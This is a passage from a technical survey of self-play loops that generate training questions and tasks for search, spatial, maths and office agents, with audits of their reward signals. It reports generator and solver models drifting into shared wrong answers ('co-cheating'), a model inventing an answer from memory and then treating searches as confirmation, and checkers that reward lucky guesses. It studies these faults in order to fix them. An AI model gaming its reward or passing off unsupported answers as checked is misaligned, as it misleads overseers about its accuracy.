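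*SearchMaster* makes the generator build an evidence chain before it writes a question. The generator picks a person, place or fact from a starting document, searches for a connected document, takes a new fact from that, and continues. It must then write a question that requires the whole chain. The rewritten navigation school question uses this kind of chain.

Each question then goes through four filters. The system checks that the generator used its tools enough and that the chain, question and answer are all present. The frozen checker judges whether the documents support the answer and whether the chain makes sense. The checker also tries to answer the question without tools, and the system drops the question if the checker succeeds.

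To measure the effect, the researchers generated 10,000 questions with each of three set-ups and had GLM-5, a model from another developer, classify them.

| Generator | Truly multi-hop | Only looks multi-hop | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, ordinary prompt | 24.2% | 47.1% | 28.7% |
| Untrained model, evidence chains | 45.6% | 38.6% | 15.8% |
| Trained model, evidence chains | 78.6% | 15.0% | 6.4% |

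Invalid questions either leaked their answer or had an answer the documents did not support. The chains help even without training, but prompting alone still leaves more than half of the questions faulty.

### Rewarding the shortest successful search

The generator's reward depends on how much searching a question requires. The solver makes eight attempts. If h is the smallest number of different search queries in any successful attempt, the reward is

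r = 0.2 + 0.8 × min(h / 10, 1).

The reward is only 0.2 if all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail. It stops rising beyond ten searches, so the generator gains nothing from making the search any longer.

The first draft of the navigation school question would earn 0.2, because every attempt succeeded. The solver answered the rewritten version in half of its attempts, and the shorter successful attempt took four searches, so that version would earn 0.52. If either successful attempt had taken only one search, the reward would drop to 0.28. R-Zero's formula depends only on the pass rate, so it would give the rewritten version the maximum reward of 1 in either case.

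SAGE's difficulty test used the same minimum, and the reward has the same bias towards questions with few successful attempts. Suppose that each successful attempt takes either 4 or 10 searches with equal probability. A question with one success then earns 0.76 on average and a question with four earns 0.55, although successful attempts take the same number of searches on average for both. Wrong reference answers also tend to be more common among questions with few successes.

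During training, the model increasingly opened documents instead of searching for new ones. In the worst attempts, 56% of the surplus openings were of pages it had already seen. *SearchMaster* discourages this with a further penalty, subtracting up to 0.5 from the reward as the ratio of openings to searches rises from 1.5 to 2.5. At two openings per search, the penalty is 0.25.

Training used only 1,280 starting documents and no human-written questions. The main test was BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 difficult questions with its own document collection. On it, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model doubled its accuracy from 30.1% to 60.2%, and the 27-billion-parameter model improved from 54.5% to 72.3%. Both models also improved on all five tests that used the live web. Across all six benchmarks, the smaller model's average rose from 38.2% to 51.5% and the larger model's from 51.3% to 62.5%.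 These results are stronger evidence than *Autodata*'s results on its own computer science questions, because the loop had no part in writing the tests.

The researchers also trained the smaller model with parts of the method removed.

| Version | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|
| Before training | 30.1% |
| Self-play rewarded by pass rate | 45.2% |
| With evidence chains | 53.3% |
| With search-depth reward | 52.9% |
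| With both | 57.7% |
| With both and the opening penalty | 60.2% |

Ordinary self-play with the same filters produced half of the total gain. Evidence chains and the search-depth reward each added about 8 points alone, but together they added only 12.5, so they partly solve the same problem. The last 2.5 points could be due to chance on a test of this size.

When the reward depended on the pass rate, the shortest successful search settled at two or three queries late in training. With the search-depth reward, it stayed between eight and ten. The solver improved in both cases, so a pass rate near one half was not enough to keep the questions deep.

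Because the checker is a copy of the model that training started from, it may misread a page in the same way as the generator. The only outside check on the questions comes from another model, GLM-5, which classified 6.4% of them as invalid.

### Feedback in the form of a label

A generator can also get useful feedback without reading a trace or changing its weights. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Ouroboros-Spatial*, using questions about distances, sizes and positions in filmed rooms. (They are not the team behind Absolute Zero.) The generator sees video frames and 3D measurements of the room. It then writes a question and a short program that computes the reference answer from the measurements.

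The solver trains by imitating these answers. During training, the system records the probability that the solver assigns to each token of the reference answer and uses the geometric mean as the solver's confidence. If the answer "140" has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6, the confidence is the cube root of 0.27, or about 0.65. A question counts as easy above 0.9, hard below 0.1 and "frontier" in between. In the next round, the generator receives its earlier questions about the same room with these labels, along with instructions to write more frontier questions.

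The prompt advises the generator to avoid questions resembling either the easy or the hard ones. It says that hard questions "may be ambiguous, noisy, or beyond the model's current capability". This is sensible because the "hard" label doesn't show whether the solver or the reference answer is wrong. Avoiding all hard questions loses some good ones but keeps the loop from generating more questions like the flawed ones.

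Code can run without errors and still produce an answer that is wrong for the question. Zhao and colleagues give two examples of faulty questions that rule-based pipelines produce from the same kind of data. One asks for the longest side of a dishwasher, which the measurements put at 88 centimetres, but the dishwasher appears in none of the 32 frames. The other asks how many sofas a room contains, and the recorded answer is three because someone labelled two armchairs as sofas. To catch such cases, the generator compares each question and answer with the frames before accepting them, and it rejected both of these.

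After four rounds and 25,600 questions, the 4-billion-parameter model's score on VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning, had risen from 52.8 to 62.7. Without the difficulty labels, it reached 61.2. The labels therefore added 1.5 points of the 9.9-point gain, and most of the rest came from generating and filtering the questions. In this one measurement, which SAGE's experiments left out, a bare verdict adds a modest benefit. A fifth round added almost nothing to the larger model's score.

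### How difficulty relates to learning

Evidence from ordinary training also favours moderate difficulty. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared models trained on 3,036 easy, medium or hard programming questions. Training on easy questions gave the fastest early progress, but models trained on medium questions did as well or better in the end. The model trained only on hard questions fell behind on the programming test.

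However, difficulty estimates based on a handful of attempts are unreliable. Under *Autodata*'s scientific rule, a question that the weak solver gets right half of the time has a 31% chance of being judged hard enough. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) found that sets of supposedly unlearnable problems were much less stable than the label suggests. Models improved on such problems at about a third of the rate for learnable ones. A loop that discards every question its solver fails may therefore lose some that the solver would have learned from slowly.

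Two methods from the autumn measure the value of a question in other ways. *SynCo* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains the generator with a reward that multiplies three scores for the quality of the task, the reliability of its answer, and how mixed the solver's results are. A question with a doubtful answer therefore earns little, even if the solver gets it right exactly half of the time. An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 78.7% on eight mathematics tests with the trained generator and 75.9% with an untrained one. The reliability score still depends on the system's own checks.

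*CompassPlay* (2026) drops difficulty from the generator's reward. It estimates how training on a task would change the solver's weights, and rewards the generator if that change points in the same direction as the change from training on a set of reference problems. On the 3,323 Lean theorems that Bailey and colleagues also used, it needed 40% less computing time than a difficulty-based reward to solve the same number of theorems, with one run of each method. In the coding experiments, the reference problems come with known correct solutions, so the generator's target comes from outside the loop.

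## September 2026: generator and solver learn the same errors

In the spring experiments, running every program before training on it prevented collapse. A loop that writes questions about documents has no such check. In September 2026, researchers went back through every training step of one such loop, Dr. Zero, and checked its answers against the documents. The generator and solver agreed more often as training went on, but a growing share of the answers they agreed on were wrong.

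### How Dr. Zero rewards a question

Researchers at Meta and the University of Illinois introduced Dr. Zero in January 2026. Two copies of one base model act as generator and solver, and both can search Wikipedia. The generator receives a Wikipedia passage and a target of one to four hops. It can write a one-hop question from the passage alone, and each further hop requires another search. The solver sees only the question and makes five attempts. If k of them match the reference answer, the generator's reward is

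r = (5 − k) / 4 when k is 1 to 4, and 0 when k is 0 or 5.

One match earns 1 and four matches earn 0.25. This is Absolute Zero's reward on a slightly larger scale, plus up to 0.5 for correct formatting. *Dr. Zero* also tested a reward that, like R-Zero's, peaks when the solver is right about half the time. After one round, the average score was 29.5% with that reward and 30.4% with the standard one.

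GRPO normally compares several questions written from the same passage, each with its own set of solver attempts. Four questions with four attempts each take 20 runs per passage. Dr. Zero takes six, because it writes one question per passage and compares its reward with those of other questions that have the same number of hops. For a 3-billion-parameter model, this cut generator training from about 85 to 33 GPU-hours per round.

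In *Dr. Zero*, the generator trains for 50 steps, then writes questions that the solver trains on for another 50. After three rounds, the 3-billion-parameter solver averaged 32.6% on seven question-answering benchmarks, almost equal to the 32.7% of Search-R1, a search agent trained on human-annotated questions. A 7-billion-parameter solver improved from 36.6% to 37.2% in the second round, then fell to 36.0% in the third. The paper links the larger model's instability to a fault in how training handled long search records.

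The generator's prompt requires the passage or the search results to support every step, but no other model checks that they do. According to the paper, this instruction and the zero reward for questions whose answers the solver never matches reduce wrong and ambiguous answers but don't eliminate them.

### How one wrong answer can spread

One of the paper's examples of a generated question has a wrong reference answer. The source passage is about Steven Febey, an Australian rules footballer who played for Melbourne. The generated question is which Melbourne player appeared alongside Febey in both the 1988 and 2000 grand finals, and the reference answer is Robert Harvey. But Febey was the only Melbourne player in both finals, and Harvey spent his whole playing career at another club, St Kilda.

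According to the trace, the mistake began when the first search did not produce a second player and the model suggested Harvey "based on historical knowledge" instead. It then searched for Harvey's name together with Melbourne and the two finals, and took the results as confirmation.

In an invented continuation of this example, one of the solver's five attempts also ends with Harvey. The generator receives the maximum reward of 1. When the solver trains on this question, the attempt that named Harvey gets an advantage of +2 and the other four get −0.5 each, even if one of them correctly found that Febey was the only player. Training therefore makes the solver more likely to place Harvey at Melbourne.

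In the next round, the generator gets the same passage and asks which club Harvey played for in 2000, with Melbourne as the reference answer. The original solver would have found St Kilda every time, so the question would have earned nothing. The trained solver answers Melbourne in two of its five attempts, so the question earns 0.75, the same as a sound question with two matches.

A single wrong label would probably not do this much damage. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* found that a question's own update accounts for less than 1% of the change in a model's answer to that question, because every other question in the batch changes the same weights. In the five models it measured, errors in majority-vote labels were no more aligned across questions than random rewards, so they largely cancelled out. Errors from a shared document may not cancel out. If the generator writes several questions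 from the Febey passage and places Harvey at Melbourne in all of them, the updates push the solver in the same direction.

The reward also limits how much the generator benefits. It is highest for an error that the solver has just begun to repeat, and zero once all five attempts repeat it.

### An audit of every training step

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens in practice in *False Frontiers*. (This is not the Chen who co-wrote the survey of self-improving systems.) They ran Dr. Zero's loop for three rounds with the 4- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5. Each round was shorter than in the original, with 18 generator updates and 25 solver updates. At each update, they saved the source document, the reference answer and the solver's five answers.

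After training ended, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra worked out its own answer to each question from the source document and graded the saved answers against it. It left about 14% of cases undecided because it could not find enough support for a verdict. The audit did not affect training. Chen and colleagues used a model because a person would have had to retrace a search through unfamiliar documents for each question.

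Every comparison between a reference answer and a solver answer can mislead the loop in two ways. In false agreement, the solver earns a reward for a wrong answer. In *lost credit*, the solver is right but earns nothing because the reference answer is wrong. The match rate that the loop observes is therefore

match rate = solver's true accuracy + false agreement − lost credit.

In the first round, false agreement made up 0.4% of comparisons for the 4B model and 0.3% for the 9B model. By the third, it had risen to 6.1% and 8.8%, while lost credit had fallen. The 4B model's third-round match rate was 71.0%, which equals its true accuracy of 66.9% plus 6.1% false agreement minus 2.0% lost credit. The 9B model's match rate was 75.2% and its true accuracy was 68.9%. The match rate therefore overstated accuracy by about 4 percentage points for the 4B model and 6 for the 9B model.

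Chen and colleagues call this pattern *co-cheating* but stress that the term does not imply deliberate coordination. Harder questions alone would not explain the pattern, because they should make the solver miss the reference answer more often rather than repeat the same mistake.

About a quarter of the reference answers were wrong in the third round. The solver repeated the generator's mistake in roughly 24% of those cases for the 4B model and 33% for the 9B, estimated by dividing false agreement by the share of wrong reference answers. The earlier Bayes example assumed 30%. If a filter had accepted every match in this round, about 9% of the accepted answers would have been wrong for the 4B model and 12% for the 9B.

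The generator and solver began as copies of one model, yet at the start they gave the same wrong answer in fewer than one comparison in 200. That is far less often than multiple-choice tests had suggested. Most of the false agreement in the third round seems to have come from training in the loop.

### Six extra answers per question

An obvious remedy is to check each question before training on it. In *multi-sample verification* (MSV), the model answers the question three times with the source document and three times without it, never seeing the generator's draft answer. If at least two of the three answers agree in each condition, and the two majority answers match, the question enters the training set with that answer as its new reference answer. Otherwise the system rejects the question.

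MSV lowered false agreement only from 6.1% to 5.7% for the 4B model and from 8.8% to 7.2% for the 9B model. According to the audit, 74.7% of the 4B model's reference answers were correct both with and without MSV.

MSV has the usual weakness of majority votes. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* shows that, with two possible answers, a large vote settles on the wrong one whenever a single attempt is right less than half the time. Suppose there are two plausible answers, all six attempts are independent, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. Both majorities are right 80% of the time and wrong 1% of the time, so the check works well. If each attempt has a 70% chance of being wrong, both majorities are wrong 61% of the time and right only 5% of the time. Almost every question of this kind that passes then has a wrong answer that six attempts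 appear to support.

### CrossFit: a solver that has not trained on the document

Chen and colleagues then changed which solver scores the generator's questions. Their method, CrossFit, splits the source documents into two groups, A and B, and trains an extra solver on the questions from each. The solver trained on A scores new questions from B, and the solver trained on B scores new questions from A. The reward formula stays the same. The main solver, the agent the developer wants to improve, still trains on all the accepted questions but no longer influences the generator's reward. The name comes from a statistical technique in which a model makes predictions only for data it has not been fitted to.

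In the football example, the Febey passage might fall in group A. The main solver and the extra solver for A both train on the false claim about Harvey. When the generator asks about Harvey's club in the next round, the question goes to the solver trained on B. That solver has never earned a reward for placing Harvey at Melbourne, so it will probably answer St Kilda in every attempt, and the generator will earn no reward for the question.

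The table compares the methods after three rounds. Each cell gives the 4B result, then the 9B result. The benchmark average covers seven collections of questions, and the cost is the GPU time each run reserved.

| Method | Correct reference answers | False agreement | Benchmark average | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – | 38.4%, 40.9% | – |
| Dr. Zero | 74.7%, 73.7% | 6.1%, 8.8% | 40.0%, 42.8% | 379, 476 |
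| MSV | 74.7%, 77.0% | 5.7%, 7.2% | 40.7%, 43.6% | 719, 903 |
| CrossFit | 81.9%, 85.1% | 3.0%, 3.7% | 48.8%, 51.2% | 650, 854 |
| MSV and CrossFit | 84.3%, 87.8% | 2.0%, 1.7% | 49.1%, 51.5% | 990, 1,281 |

CrossFit roughly halved false agreement and raised the benchmark average over Dr. Zero by 8.8 and 8.4 points with the two base models. It also beat Search-R1, which scored 40.1% and 43.4% with the same models. Adding MSV lowered false agreement further, but it raised the benchmark average by only 0.3 points and used far more resources.

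The false-agreement figures make CrossFit look somewhat better than it is. The audit examines the answers that determine the generator's reward, which under CrossFit come from the extra solvers. The main solver still trains on the wrong reference answers and may repeat them. The benchmarks are a better test because they measure the main solver on questions from outside the loop.

The benchmark gain is surprisingly large. With the same number of updates to the main solver, ordinary Dr. Zero improved on the untrained models by less than 2 points and CrossFit by more than 10. The only difference was in the questions. CrossFit began to affect them in the second round, when it led by 4.2 and 4.3 points, and its lead doubled in the third.

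More accurate reference answers probably explain part of this. If the generator gets no reward for answers that an outside solver cannot reproduce, training should push it toward questions with correct answers. But accuracy alone doesn't seem to be enough, since MSV raised it by 3.3 points for the 9B model and improved benchmark scores by only 0.8. CrossFit may also have changed the difficulty or variety of the questions.

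The benchmark has 1,325 questions, so the choice of questions alone is unlikely to explain an 8-point difference. Variation between training runs is harder to rule out, because the paper reports only one run of each method. The scoring is also lenient and favours longer answers, because an answer counts as correct if the expected phrase appears anywhere in it.

### The same questions with different solvers

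CrossFit changes the solver that scores the questions, and it also changes the questions themselves through the reward. To separate these effects, Chen and colleagues saved 3,000 questions with their reference answers and had several solvers answer them. The solvers differed only in what they had trained on.

| Solver that scores the questions | False agreement, 4B | False agreement, 9B |
|---|---|---|
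| Main solver, as in Dr. Zero | 5.8% | 7.3% |
| Extra solver trained on the same documents | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| Extra solver trained on all documents | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Extra solver, questions divided at random | 5.0% | 6.2% |
| Extra solver trained only on other documents | 0.4% | 0.1% |

A separate solver made little difference if it had trained on questions from the same documents, even if it had not trained on the exact questions it scored. If the system generates three questions from a document and divides them at random, the solver that scores one of them has a 75% chance of having trained on at least one of the others, and it may have learned the same error from them.

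When the solver had trained only on other documents, false agreement almost disappeared. Its true accuracy also rose, from 68.7% to 77.0% for the 4B model and from 71.7% to 86.8% for the 9B. Results were nearly the same when the extra solvers had half as much training, with false agreement at 0.5% and 0.2%. That version used 36% to 40% more compute than Dr. Zero, while full CrossFit used 72% to 79% more. The benchmark results come from the full version.

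The replay is the strongest evidence that training on a document's wrong answers causes the false agreement, because the questions and reference answers were identical throughout. It also suggests a limit on what CrossFit can do in a live loop, where the generator keeps adapting to the solvers that score it and false agreement was still 3.0% and 3.7%. The two groups can also contain related documents. If the Febey passage is in A and an article about the 2000 final is in B, the generator could make the same mistake from both, and both extra solvers would learn it.

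A developer with enough documents might avoid the problem more easily by using each one only once. *SearchMaster* comes close to this, though it doesn't present it as a defence. It draws its few starting documents at random from a very large collection, so its solver will rarely get a question from a document it has already trained on. An error could still spread between questions from related documents.

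### Limits of the audit and of CrossFit

All the false-agreement figures depend on GPT-6 Astra's judgement, and the paper reports no human check of its verdicts. If GPT-6 Astra makes the same mistake as the Qwen models, it counts a false agreement as a true one. It also left 14% of cases undecided, which is more than the share it judged to be false agreements. The undecided share was nearly the same for every method, so it probably does not explain the differences between them, but the actual amount of false agreement could be higher or lower than reported.

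Both models in the experiment are small and belong to one family, and the training was short. Larger models might make fewer mistakes when writing questions, or might learn the remaining mistakes faster. The larger of the two models ended with more false agreement, but two models are not enough to establish a trend.

CrossFit can only protect against errors that a solver learns during the loop, because both extra solvers start from the same base model. If that model placed Harvey at Melbourne before training, both would probably repeat the mistake whichever documents they trained on.

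Even a correct answer key may not fix an error of this kind. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) studied a loop in which running code supplies the answers. It found that self-play cannot directly correct a belief if the model almost never produces a correct attempt, because the reward then has almost nothing to reinforce. When training did correct a belief, all the useful examples lay on one side of it, so the model could learn a shifted rule instead of the true one. The paper recommends testing neighbouring cases to see what the model has learned.

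### DiagEvo: a memory of the solver's mistakes

Mathematics loops have a related problem, but they have no source documents to divide the questions by. In *Learning What to Practice*, Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the labels accurate by other means. (They are not the team behind Self-Play SWE-RL.) Their system, DiagEvo, extends R-Zero's loop and takes its majority-vote pseudo-labels from 12 solver answers instead of ten.

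DiagEvo adds an *error memory*. A separate language model, which the loop does not train, compares two attempts at the same question, one that matches the pseudo-label and one that does not. It finds the earliest step where their reasoning differs and describes the underlying weakness in 10 to 20 words. The generator's next prompts ask for questions that test these weaknesses, and the most frequent weaknesses appear most often. The generator also writes some questions without this guidance so that the loop can discover new weaknesses. DiagEvo therefore combines reward feedback with a form of trace feedback in which the generator receives a general lesson from the traces instead of a fault to repair in one question.

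In one case, the solver was given log₂(x − 1) + log₂(x − 5) = 3. Two attempts reached x = 3 ± 2√3, but only one included a check that x must be greater than 5, which rules out the smaller value. The memory recorded a failure to check solutions against the original restrictions. A later question targeted this weakness by asking for the sum of the solutions to √(x + 6) = x. An earlier version of the solver accepted both 3 and −2 and answered 1. After more training, it rejected −2 and answered 3.

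The system treats a weakness as mastered once the most common answer to each question targeting it receives, on average, at least 70% of the votes. The system then stops targeting that weakness directly, but can still combine it with a current weakness in a new question.

DiagEvo also adds a *confidence filter*. Like R-Zero, it keeps only questions of moderate difficulty, on which the leading answer receives 25% to 75% of the votes. The leading answer must also have at least 1.6 times as many votes as the runner-up, which excludes close votes that a few more attempts could reverse. For example, a vote of 6 to 4 fails, while 6 to 3 passes.

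Wei and colleagues measured label accuracy on 200 generated questions from each round. Qwen3.8-Max, a stronger model, proposed the correct answers, and people checked every one. In a version with no memory and only the moderate-difficulty rule, the solver's majority answers were 83% correct after the first round and 65% after the fifth. On the same fifth-round questions, a solver trained with the memory reached 72%, and one trained with the memory and the full filter reached 75%.

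Later rounds had harder questions, which explains part of the fall from 83% to 65%. The comparison within the fifth round is fairer because all three solvers answered the same questions. The memory added 7 points, or 14 questions, and the filter added another 3 points, or only six questions. With both, a quarter of the majority answers were still wrong.

The memory also kept the questions shorter. Without it, their average length grew from 46 to 169 words over five rounds, while with it the average settled near 73. The questions got harder over time in both versions, so the extra length was not necessary for difficulty. Diagnosing the errors and maintaining the memory took 5.7% of the training time.

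The 8-billion-parameter solver averaged 72.3% on five mathematics tests with DiagEvo and 67.8% with R-Zero. With DiagEvo, the score peaked in the fifth round and fell to 71.4% by the seventh. With the full filter but no memory, it peaked at 69.5% in the third round and fell to 68.0% by the seventh, so the memory delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

Wei and colleagues acknowledge that an error shared by most of the solver's attempts can still pass the filter. Such an error can also lead to false entries in the memory. If most attempts at the logarithm question had kept the invalid solution, the pseudo-label would have been wrong, and the attempt that checked the restriction would have counted as the failure. The diagnosing model is told that the pseudo-label may be wrong, but it is asked only to explain why the two attempts differ, not to decide which is right. The memory could then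 list a correct check as a weakness, and the system would mark that weakness as mastered once the solver consistently skipped the check.

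## Autumn 2026: repairing whole tasks and environments

A navigation school example has only a question and a reference answer, and a generator can correct either in a sentence. Tasks for agents that operate software have more parts. In *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026; not the *R-Diverse* team) build each command-line task from an instruction, a settings file, a starting workspace with files and programs, a reference solution and a hidden checker. The checker inspects the workspace after the agent finishes, so the agent doesn't have to follow the reference solution's steps.

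A mistake in any part of a task can make the task impossible, and correcting one part can make it inconsistent with another. In a small pilot by Li and colleagues, 42% of new tasks passed validation when the generator wrote the instruction first, compared with 66% when it wrote a working solution first and then fitted the checker and instruction to it.

LegoEnv, which Jiang and colleagues published in November 2026, produces office jobs that span several business applications, such as paying invoices in an accounting program and reporting the result by email. It simulates 223 open-source applications and fills them with records from public datasets. A builder agent writes the request, the checker and a reference solution, which is a list of tool calls.

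### Testing the checker before the solver starts

Suppose a company pays invoices over $10,000 only after a manager has approved them. This rule is in a policy worksheet, and the request is to pay October's invoices according to that worksheet. Invoice A, for $12,000, has approval. The builder also included Invoice B, a $15,000 invoice without approval, as a trap. The checker has two conditions: A is paid, and B is unpaid.

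LegoEnv puts each checker through five tests before any solver sees the task.

1. On the starting data, "A is paid" must be false and "B is unpaid" must be true. Otherwise the checker could give credit for work that nobody has done.
2. After the reference solution has run, both conditions must be true, which shows that an agent can satisfy them.
3. If the system leaves out the step that pays A, "A is paid" must fail. Every condition that requires an action needs a step like this.
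4. "B is unpaid" must fail in at least one possible state of the data, such as after a payment to B.
5. A reset must restore the starting data exactly, so that every attempt begins from the same place.

The builder revises the environment until it passes. In one round, 4,662 of 4,794 designs did.

These tests cannot detect a hidden requirement. Suppose the checker also requires the payment to carry the note "October run", which neither the request nor the worksheet mentions. The reference solution writes that note, so the environment passes all five tests, but an agent would have to guess it. Under a separate rule, Li and colleagues accept a task only if the reference solution passes in a fresh workspace and every requirement in the checker is stated in the instruction or can be worked out from the workspace. Running the solution checks the first condition, but checking the second requires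 comparing the checker with everything the agent can see.

A checker can also leave out something the instruction asks for. Li and colleagues measured the share of requirements in their instructions that had a matching check. The median was 42% in their first round of tasks and 57% in the fifteenth. Some of the remaining requirements may be hard to test with a script, but an agent could probably ignore others and still pass.

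### Diagnosing eight failed attempts

After the tests of the checkers, a solver, Qwen3.8-27B, attempted each of the 4,662 LegoEnv environments eight times. It passed at least once in 71.6% of them. A diagnosis agent then examined the other 1,324. For each one, it read the request, the data, the checker, the reference solution and all eight traces, and compared the best attempts with each of the checker's conditions in turn.

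The system responds to the diagnosis in one of four ways. If a shared part is broken, such as an application that many environments use, the system repairs it, which also benefits every later environment. In one simulated wiki, for example, the search tool read the query from the wrong field, so every search returned no results. If the builder has misunderstood what a type of check means, or has made the checker require something the agent was never told, the system revises the builder's instructions. If a capability is missing, the system adds an application, a type of operation or a dataset. If the environment is sound but the solver failed the task, the system keeps it unchanged as a hard task.

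The diagnosis agent attributed the failure to the checker in 52% of the unsolved environments and to the data or tools in 23%. It judged the remaining 25% sound. After 997 repairs, the solver made eight more attempts at each repaired environment and solved 777 of them, which raised the solvable share to 88.3%. Jiang and colleagues did not test how many it would have solved with eight more attempts and no repairs. That number is probably small, since most of these environments had a requirement the solver could not know about or lacked something it needed.

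Jiang and colleagues traced the repairs to 33 causes. The table shows the six most common.

| Cause | Repairs |
|---|---|
| A recipient or contact detail was missing | 144 |
| Records or fields that the task needed were missing | 140 |
| The checker selected the wrong records or miscalculated | 110 |
| The checker contradicted a visible instruction | 86 |
| The checker required an exact value that nothing stated | 81 |
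| The checker rejected a correct value in a different format | 63 |

In one case, the request allowed a separate work log for each of four properties, but the checker looked for all four property names in a single document. The repaired checker accepts either arrangement and still requires all four properties.

The main idea of LegoEnv is that environments share reusable parts, so one repair can fix many environments. In this round, though, only 12 of the 997 repairs addressed problems that originated in an application or a dataset description. Almost all the others addressed problems caused by unclear definitions of checks or lapses by the builder. Correcting those definitions or the builder's instructions also applies to later environments.

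SAGE's classifier attributed the failure to the solver for 74% of the questions on which no attempt matched, whereas LegoEnv's diagnosis agent attributed it to the environment for 75% of its unsolved tasks. One likely reason is that an office task has many more parts that can be wrong. LegoEnv also allowed eight attempts to SAGE's four, so fewer of its failures were due to chance. Neither split is exact, because a model assigned the causes in both systems. When LegoEnv's agent later sorted its repairs by cause, it traced 173 of the 695 apparent checker faults to the builder's lapses, and 60 of the 302 data and tool faults to the definitions of checks. The two sets of categories differ, so not all of these changes mean the first diagnosis was mistaken, but they show that the source of a fault is often debatable.

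The diagnosis agent examines only environments in which every attempt failed. If a checker is too lenient, the solver passes and nobody looks at the environment again. A hidden requirement can also go undetected. If one attempt in eight happens to write "October run" on the payment, the environment counts as solvable, and GRPO strongly rewards that attempt for a lucky guess.

### Repairing the files without doing the work

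*WorkFactory* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) generated 112,686 professional tasks from 612 occupations. Each task requires a document, spreadsheet or similar piece of work, and there is no checker. A stronger model attempts each task, and a smaller one learns by imitating it. If the files lack a necessary fact, the stronger model may make one up, and the smaller model then learns from that example.

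Before any files exist, a planner works backwards from the finished product, listing each fact and calculation the product depends on, where the solver will find each fact, and which results the solver must derive. A second agent then finds or writes the files. Next, a *probe solver* attempts the task using only the request and the files. It reports problems with the task, citing evidence, and tries to separate them from its own mistakes. Only a problem that prevents it from completing the minimum required work triggers a repair.

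In one example, the solver has to compare the three-year costs of four shipping carton suppliers and recommend one. Supplier C's quotation does not state whether the price includes freight. The probe reports that it cannot make a fair comparison, and a *refiner* adds a freight charge of $0.15 per carton to the quotation. The charge adds $27,900 for the 186,000 cartons in the forecast, or about $23,700 in present value at the task's 8% discount rate. This could change which supplier is cheapest, but the solver still has to do the calculation.

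The refiner may edit the request and the contents of the files, but may not add or remove files. A separate review compares the revised task with the original purpose and plan. It would reject a version that dropped the cost comparison or supplied the recommendation. If the revision fails this review or the usual file checks, the system discards the task. If it passes both, a fresh probe attempts it without seeing the earlier reports. The cycle can run for up to three rounds. In a test set of 5,000 tasks, 70% needed no repair, 20% took one round and 10% took two or three. At the end, 24 tasks were still blocked.

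The refiner could invent the freight charge because the suppliers are fictional, and any plausible figure works if the files agree on it. A generator that repairs a question about real documents cannot invent figures this way, because its answer has to match the documents.

Zeng and colleagues compared three versions of the pipeline, using 5,000 tasks from each. The first version planned only which files to create, the second also planned the facts in them, and the third added repair. They trained the same model on attempts at each set of tasks. The table shows the share of tasks with each type of serious fault and the trained model's Elo rating, which summarises head-to-head comparisons on an outside set of 220 professional tasks.

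| | Files planned | Facts planned | Facts planned, then repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files contradict one another | 32.8% | 25.7% | 4.8% |
| Result cannot be derived | 24.9% | 6.9% | 3.3% |
| Task cannot be carried out | 10.8% | 6.6% | 0.5% |
| Evidence is missing | 9.6% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Task gives away the answer or a shortcut | 1.9% | 3.4% | 0.8% |
| Trained model's Elo rating | 1245 | 1293 | 1326 |

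Planning greatly reduced the number of results that the solver could not derive, but it left many contradictions between files, most of which repair then removed. Planning also made leaked answers more common. Zeng and colleagues suspect this happens because the plan lists the results the solver should derive, and the agent building the task sometimes copies them into the request.

Planning added 48 Elo points and repair another 33. A 33-point lead means winning about 55% of comparisons. For similar models in the same paper, the 95% margin of error on a rating is 25 to 30 points, and the paper reports no repeated training runs, so the separate effect of repair is uncertain. The combined gain of 81 points is more certain. The choice of model to imitate mattered more. In an experiment with 30,000 tasks, replacing DeepSeek-V4-Flash with GLM-5.3 raised the rating by 235 points.

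The fault rates probably make the repair step look more effective than it is. The probe that triggers the repairs also produces the final report, and the loop stops once the probe reports no blocking problem, even if it has missed one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also did all the planning, building, probing and repair. If it treats the price as including freight when writing the quotation, it may do the same when probing and report no problem.

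### Broken websites

Agents that use web browsers can train on generated websites, but these often look right and do not work. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues examined 500 such sites in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (August 2026), in areas such as shopping, banking and healthcare, and found an average of 12.4 faults per site. For example, a checkout link might lead nowhere, a price might read "TBD", or a product might cost $49 on one page and $59 on another. A search for a working sequence of actions found one for only 48.6% of the sites' tasks.

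The system first uses ordinary code to find unreachable pages, dead links and invalid database fields. Four GPT-4 agents then look for faults in layout, content, consistency between pages and the feasibility of the tasks. The system repairs the faults in order of importance, starting with any that cause others, and rechecks the affected pages after each repair. It may restore a link, copy the correct price from the database to every page, or add a missing button.

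| Method | Faults per site | Tasks with a working path | Tasks people completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 12.4 | 48.6% | 36.9% |
| Code checks only | 9.8 | 53.2% | 27.2% |
| Full system | 3.3 | 94.8% | 91.4% |

With code checks alone, the sites had fewer faults and more tasks had a working path, but people completed fewer of the tasks. Zhang and colleagues note that such checks miss faults in the workflow, which explains why the improvement was small but not why people completed fewer tasks. Some repairs may have made things worse, for example by redirecting a dead link to the wrong page.

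The full system can also repair things that are not broken. It acts on a reported fault if either the agents' combined confidence or the fault's severity is above a threshold, so a single agent that wrongly reports a severe fault can trigger a repair to a working page. The loop stops when no serious reported faults remain and every task has a working path. Neither condition tests whether a repair was needed.

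Zhang and colleagues also put faults back into repaired sites to see which did the most harm to a small agent trained on those sites. Content errors were the most common but often had little effect. Missing submit buttons, inaccessible forms and impossible goals did the most damage, because the agent failed whatever it tried. Removing the feasibility check lowered the trained agent's success rate on new generated sites from 58.7% to 38.5%. A repair system that only minimises the number of faults may therefore concentrate on ones that do little harm.

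### How a repair can spoil a sound task

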